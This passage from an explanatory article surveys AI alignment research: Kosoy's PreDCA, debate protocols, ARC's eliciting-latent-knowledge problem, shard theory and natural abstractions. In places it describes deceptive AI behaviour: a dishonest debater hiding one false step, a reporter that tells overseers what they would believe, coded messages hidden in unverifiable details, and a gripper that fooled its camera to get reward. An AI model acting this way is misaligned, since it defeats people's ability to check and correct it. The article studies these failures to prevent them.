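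Kosoy acknowledged a gap in the test for precursors. If a hypothesis includes the user building the AI as a fixed fact, it may contain no alternative in which the user does something else, so the test fails to detect the user. A possible fix is to consider looser versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether the AI is created. The AI also has to distinguish people from animals and other precursors. A mistake there could be permanent, because an AI that has misidentified its users might have no reason to listen when the real ones object.

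### Debate in theory and in training

Theorists have improved debate considerably since 2018. The original analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. In later protocols, an honest debater can beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited power while using only about as much computation as solving the problem directly would take. The human judge makes only a fixed number of rulings, however long the computation is.

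A dishonest AI can also hide one false step among 1,000 plausible ones. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, one AI (the prover) breaks a claim into steps and another (the estimator) estimates the probability that each step is true. The estimator can give every step a high probability and still give the conclusion a low one. The prover must then show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the false step is either.

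The guarantee holds only if the argument does not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. It also applies only when both AIs play well, which training may not achieve. When researchers trained language models on this protocol, the models did not behave as the theory predicts. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between the theory and how training adjusts a network, and concluded that insufficient scale was not the only cause. This supports Kosoy's point that a protocol can look safe in theory and still fail because nobody understands how deep learning generalizes.

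Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested models on questions about long texts, with other language models as judges. The judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single AI to persuade the judge unopposed brought no such improvement, so the gain seems to come from having an opponent.

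*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports experimental results that one reader called mildly positive. It also raises the possibility that a critic from the same model family as the judge would miss the same errors. A debate between two copies of one model might have the same weakness, because neither copy can point out a flaw that both overlook.

*An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* proposes slightly superhuman quantilizers and uses debate in training, which is close to Kosoy's combination. In its experiments on images of handwritten digits, accuracy was about 95 percent with debate and about 90 percent with one-sided advice. But a picture of a digit can't stop a judge from reasoning, so the experiments provide little evidence about the danger that led Kosoy to add quantilization.

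In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that developers still need a good way to choose between two wrong answers so that training pushes the model in the right direction. He also discusses the argument that a method for truthfulness would solve alignment, because people could ask a truthful AI what they needed to know. This would require the AI to report what it knows, including facts that no judge could check.

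### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the attempt to get such reports. Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the problem in December 2021 using the example of an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

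Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those cases. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, reports the predictor's latent knowledge. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person looking at the screen would believe. If asked whether the diamond is still there after the theft, the direct translator would answer no and the human simulator would answer yes.

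In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to get the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, and ARC then looked for new ones.

One group of proposals would reward a reporter whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been hacked. But a human simulator could vary its answers without becoming more honest. It could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describe it.

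Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help, but a dishonest reporter could also pass coded information to the second AI through its choice of words. Developers could prevent this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. The reporter might then hide the code in details that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

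A subtler idea is to penalize a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the predictor's state changes only slightly. Suppose a series of thieves put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, each faster than the last, until one finishes between two frames. The last two attempts are almost the same, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers about them, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes it very little but reverses its meaning, so the penalty would fall on the direct translator.

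Like Kosoy, ARC rejects a proposal that could plausibly fail, in this case by producing the wrong reporter, even if it would work on most systems. A counterexample does not show that the failure is likely, and ARC said that some of its later counterexamples required additional pessimistic assumptions.

On 9 December 2021, shortly before ARC published its report, Kosoy warned that an AI learning from human labels could make a similar error. It might learn the concept "would be labeled by humans as such-and-such" instead of the concept people intended. For example, an AI trained to recognize stolen diamonds could learn to recognize diamonds that people would label as stolen. The two concepts match on every correctly labeled example but differ when someone deceives the labelers.

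Researchers have since proved a version of this limit for ELK. Even with perfect feedback, no training method that relies only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest AI. For example, if people can verify the answers to 10,000 training questions, an honest reporter and a human simulator may give the same 10,000 answers and earn the same reward, so the feedback doesn't favor the honest one. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that make honesty likely without guaranteeing it, or methods that examine the AI's internal workings, as many of the prize entries did.

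Another option is to train many different reporters and investigate when any of them reports that the diamond is gone. ARC broadly agreed when a reader suggested this, but said it works only if training has not pushed any reporter to give alarming answers or to disagree with the others for its own sake.

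## Do shard theory and natural abstractions explain values and concepts?

An AI meant to serve people's values needs some account of what a value is. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed one in 2022, based on how people learn. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner then worked, uses the example of a friend's smile. When a person sees the smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The result is a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

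Shards compete by bidding for plans. A child's juice shard favors plans the child expects to end in juice, and other active shards may oppose them. Turner and Pope argue that genes can't specify most values directly, because a concept such as death forms at an unpredictable place in each brain. Genes instead supply simple rewards and a general way of learning. One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. The reply was that mathematical ability is heritable too, though genes probably don't hard-code it. Genes may affect how well a brain region learns without fixing what it learns.

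Turner applied similar reasoning to AI in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that training with rewards does not by definition produce such an agent, because rewards change how an agent thinks, and the agent need not want them. In 2023 he added that the essay is about methods that use rewards to adjust an agent's behavior directly, without planning with a learned model of the world.

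Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, later summarized shard theory in nine theses, some of which go well beyond the story about the smile. One is that developers can reliably shape an AI's final values by changing when they reward it. Another is that alignment researchers need not worry about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. In the discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant found the theory a fairly good description of current language models but a poor guide to smarter ones. The participant expected that a system with more intelligence and reflection would come to maximize something, possibly its reward.

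A reader of the original essay raised the problem of deception. Developers once rewarded a robot gripper for appearing to grasp an object, and it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. A defender of shard theory answered that humans are the only known minds to have developed human-compatible values, and that if reinforcement produced those values, anyone who says it will fail in AI has to explain why AI would be different. That is a fair demand, but critics could answer that people's values may depend largely on inborn rewards and learning biases, which developers don't know how to copy.

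Kosoy does not appear to have published a critique of shard theory. Her closest remarks are in a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. She accepts that a trained system may pursue the right goal only in its training environment, but adds that deep learning differs from evolution in important ways, as Pope has also argued. She describes an AI with two parts, one that learns a model of the world and one that searches for plans that score well in that model. The planner is limited by computing power rather than training data, so the main question is whether the world model generalizes correctly. Turner's 2023 note excludes this kind of design from his claim, so the two positions are compatible.

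### When does a policy have a goal?

Kosoy has her own account of agency, which she did not present as an objection to shard theory. It starts from an agent's behavior, regardless of what produces that behavior. In a May 2020 shortform note, she defined the goal-directed intelligence of a policy, which is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation. A policy has goal-directed intelligence g if, for some prior (a set of starting beliefs) and some utility function (a score for outcomes), every policy that does at least as well is more complex than the prior and utility function together by at least g. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the object being measured.

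For example, suppose it takes 300 bits to describe a chess player's starting beliefs about opponents and 200 bits to describe winning. If the shortest program that wins as often takes 10,000 bits, the player's goal-directed intelligence is at least 9,500. But a 100-bit program wins as often as a player who always makes the first legal move on a list. That is less than the 500 bits needed to describe the beliefs and the goal, so saying that this player wants to win explains nothing.

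In 2023 David Krueger, an AI researcher, challenged the definition with a reward function that copies the policy. It gives the agent a point whenever the agent follows its policy, so any policy, even a random list of moves, gets a perfect score. But describing this reward function means describing the policy. If the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, so does the reward function, and the prior adds another 300. For the policy to have goal-directed intelligence g on this basis, its 10,000 bits would have to be at least 10,300 + g. That makes g at most −300, so the copied reward function doesn't make the policy count as goal-directed.

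An agent made of shards could still score highly under the definition. Suppose a person's aims vary so much with the situation that a utility function for them needs 100 exceptions, each taking 50 bits to describe. The exceptions add 5,000 bits to the description, but they may also make the person's achievements harder for a short program to match. The definition gives a way to assess whether one utility function usefully summarizes the shards, which matters for PreDCA because that protocol has to infer its users' goals from what they do.

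### Influence and utility

In January 2025 Kosoy gave a separate reason to expect powerful systems to resemble utility maximizers. People worry about AI agents because they can have a large influence on the world. Suppose a system could ensure that a town builds a school, or that it builds a hospital, but flips a coin to choose between them. By flipping the coin, it gives up some of its influence over the outcome. A system with locally maximal influence never does this, so it never picks an option equivalent to a lottery over its other options.

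The rest of the argument treats each option, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, as a point in space. If there are finitely many options, the ones that are not lotteries over others are the corners of a shape with flat sides. Each corner has a direction in which it lies farther out than any other point. A direction corresponds to a utility function, and the farthest point in that direction has the highest expected utility. A system that picks a corner therefore acts as if it were maximizing the corresponding function.

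The commenter harfe corrected the argument, and in general the result is only an approximation. If there are infinitely many options, the shape can have curved sides, like a running track. The point where a straight section meets a curve is not a mixture of other points, but no utility function makes it the only best choice. The only direction in which nothing lies farther out than this point is at right angles to the straight section, and every point on that section is equally far out in that direction. Points on the curve arbitrarily close to the meeting point are each the only best choice for some utility function.

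This applies to competing shards. If chance cues decide each morning whether a person's juice shard or health shard wins, the person gets juice or water at random, even though they could have had either for certain. Settling the conflict would increase the person's influence. A reader asked whether shard-based agents would eventually become expected utility maximizers, and a defender of shard theory agreed that many would but called this a fairly mild claim. On this view, agents develop a utility function to evaluate their own decisions, so it reflects values they already have.

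The influence argument doesn't determine which utility function the shards would settle on. It also doesn't limit how complicated that function can be, so a system that deterministically follows an arbitrary list of instructions could pass the test. The 2020 definition excludes such a system by penalizing goals that take longer to describe.

### Concepts that many minds share

In shard theory, an agent's values concern things in its model of the world, such as friends or juice, so it matters whether an AI's model contains the same things as a person's. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth proposes that most systems have short summaries that are mostly enough to predict their effects on distant things, that human concepts typically are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. For example, a tank of gas contains an enormous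 number of molecules, but someone who wants to predict its effect on a distant machine needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. If the hypothesis is right, people could look for a familiar concept inside an AI and point the AI's goals at it.

Kosoy agrees with part of this. Yudkowsky argued that what people need to teach an AI is weird and complicated. She answered that much of it amounts to finding another agent and working out what it values, and that "agents" and "values" are natural concepts. PreDCA relies on this. Kosoy attributes its remaining complicated parts to the need to defend against malign hypotheses.

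Wentworth's mathematical case begins with the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game. As information passes along a chain, each step can lose information about the start but can't add any. Far down the chain, all that remains is what each step passes on unchanged. In a sealed and insulated tank, for instance, collisions scramble the molecules' positions but conserve their total energy. In their critique *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner formally prove this theorem and another of Wentworth's results, but also argue that several key claims lack theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed. He had assumed that the surviving information would fit in a short summary, and he conceded that this assumption came from intuitions about physics and may not hold in general.

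Kosoy called the critique a great review and added an objection to the research program. If the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, Kosoy wrote, researchers have to study learning itself and find out which abstractions a learner can acquire with realistic amounts of data and computation.

Encryption shows that a good summary can exist without any practical learner being able to find it. Suppose a transmitter counts upward from one and encrypts each number with the same secret 128-bit key. The key is a very short summary of the whole broadcast, and in principle a few of the encrypted numbers are enough to determine it. But if the cipher is sound, no practical learner will ever find the key, and the broadcast will look like noise.

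### Wentworth's reply

Kosoy had raised the point with Wentworth earlier, after he wrote that the core theory was about 80 percent nailed down. She asked for a proof that his formalism describes something essential to learning. The proof would show that a learner can efficiently learn hypotheses built from his hierarchies of abstractions, and that it can no longer do so if one removes any part he considers important.

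Wentworth answered that this was "entirely the wrong question". He argued that many different minds won't necessarily converge on something just because a learner can learn it efficiently, and that learners might converge on some hypotheses of the kind his theory describes even if they can't handle all of them. He wanted to know whether abstraction in his sense is useful to a wide variety of minds, whatever else they are doing, and acknowledged that nobody had settled this. He hoped to find out with a "pragmascope", a program that would extract the concepts a trained network uses.

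Kosoy asked Wentworth how to state his question rigorously. She wanted to know what would show that his kind of abstraction was useful to a particular learner with a particular set of hypotheses. Wentworth did not answer in that exchange. He is right that efficient learning does not guarantee convergence, but the encryption example suggests that it is nearly necessary, since practical minds can't converge on a concept that none of them can learn. Kosoy also asked for less than a complete theory. She said it would count as evidence for his approach if it produced a richer set of learnable hypotheses than existing methods do.

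Early experiments were inconclusive. Wentworth tested a method for matching what one network had learned to what another had learned. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a few misclassified or borderline images dominated the results. A different method worked better on a simple network that generates images, but revealed little about how it works inside.

### Same predictions, different concepts

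Kosoy has a related conjecture that two agents of the kind her physicalist theory describes should come to hold similar beliefs if they are in the same universe and have access to similar information. More precisely, whatever beliefs one agent has after a finite number of observations, the other should have beliefs at least as detailed after some finite number of its own. Kosoy notes that this fails for agents whose starting assumptions privilege their own point of view, because their biases differ.

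Kosoy points out that the conjecture would not establish natural abstractions even if it were true. Two agents may believe in the same world but represent it differently. For example, one might store a temperature, while the other stores only the speeds of thousands of molecules and calculates from those. Kosoy suspects that efficient learning forces agents to use some language that builds complicated hypotheses out of simple parts, and that a version of the conjecture might apply to that language. She thinks the graphical models Wentworth uses are a candidate, though she expects the right language to be somewhat different.

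Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell proved a result in 2025 that addresses this gap. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a tank of gas but use different variables in their models. Alice's model has a temperature that she can work out from either the left or the right half of the tank alone. Bob's model has a variable that accounts for everything the two halves have in common, so once he knows its value, he can learn nothing more about one half from the other. Given Bob's variable, the temperature worked out from the left must be independent of the temperature worked out from the right. But the two are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Bob's variable therefore fixes Alice's temperature, and somebody could translate from his model to hers. Wentworth and Lorell also showed that the result survives small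 errors in these conditions.

The theorem answers much of the worry about different representations, at least for concepts that meet its conditions. It does not answer Kosoy's objection about learning, because it assumes both agents have already learned to make the same predictions. It also doesn't show how hard the translation would be to compute.

### What selection produces

Kosoy has also worked on a question Wentworth raised in *Selection Theorems* (2021), namely what kind of thing an agent is, including what data structure could represent its goals or its model of the world. A selection theorem would show that pressure to perform well, whether from evolution, training or a market, tends to produce systems with a particular structure.

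In September 2024 Kosoy sketched a theorem of this type. In it, a policy with a finite description does as well as possible in the long run in an environment too complex for any finite description. If this were the only environment in which the policy did so well, "the environment where this policy is optimal" would be a finite description of it, which is impossible. If there were only ten such environments, one could list them in order, and that phrase plus a number from one to ten would be a finite description of each. So there must be infinitely many. A policy that does well in infinitely many environments, with no advance information about which one it is in, is a learning algorithm.

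A finite example shows how large the effect is. Suppose an environment takes a million bits to describe, while the policy and the reward rule together take 10,000. One way to specify the environment is to give those 10,000 bits, followed by its position in a list of all environments where the policy does well. That position must take at least 990,000 bits, so the list must have roughly 2^990,000 entries. A policy selected in one complicated environment therefore also does well in a vast number of others.

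The sketch assumes that a short policy can do well in the environment, but traps might prevent this. It also doesn't specify how the policy works internally. Two policies that succeed in the same environment might learn it with different concepts, and a policy can earn a high reward without having reward as its goal.
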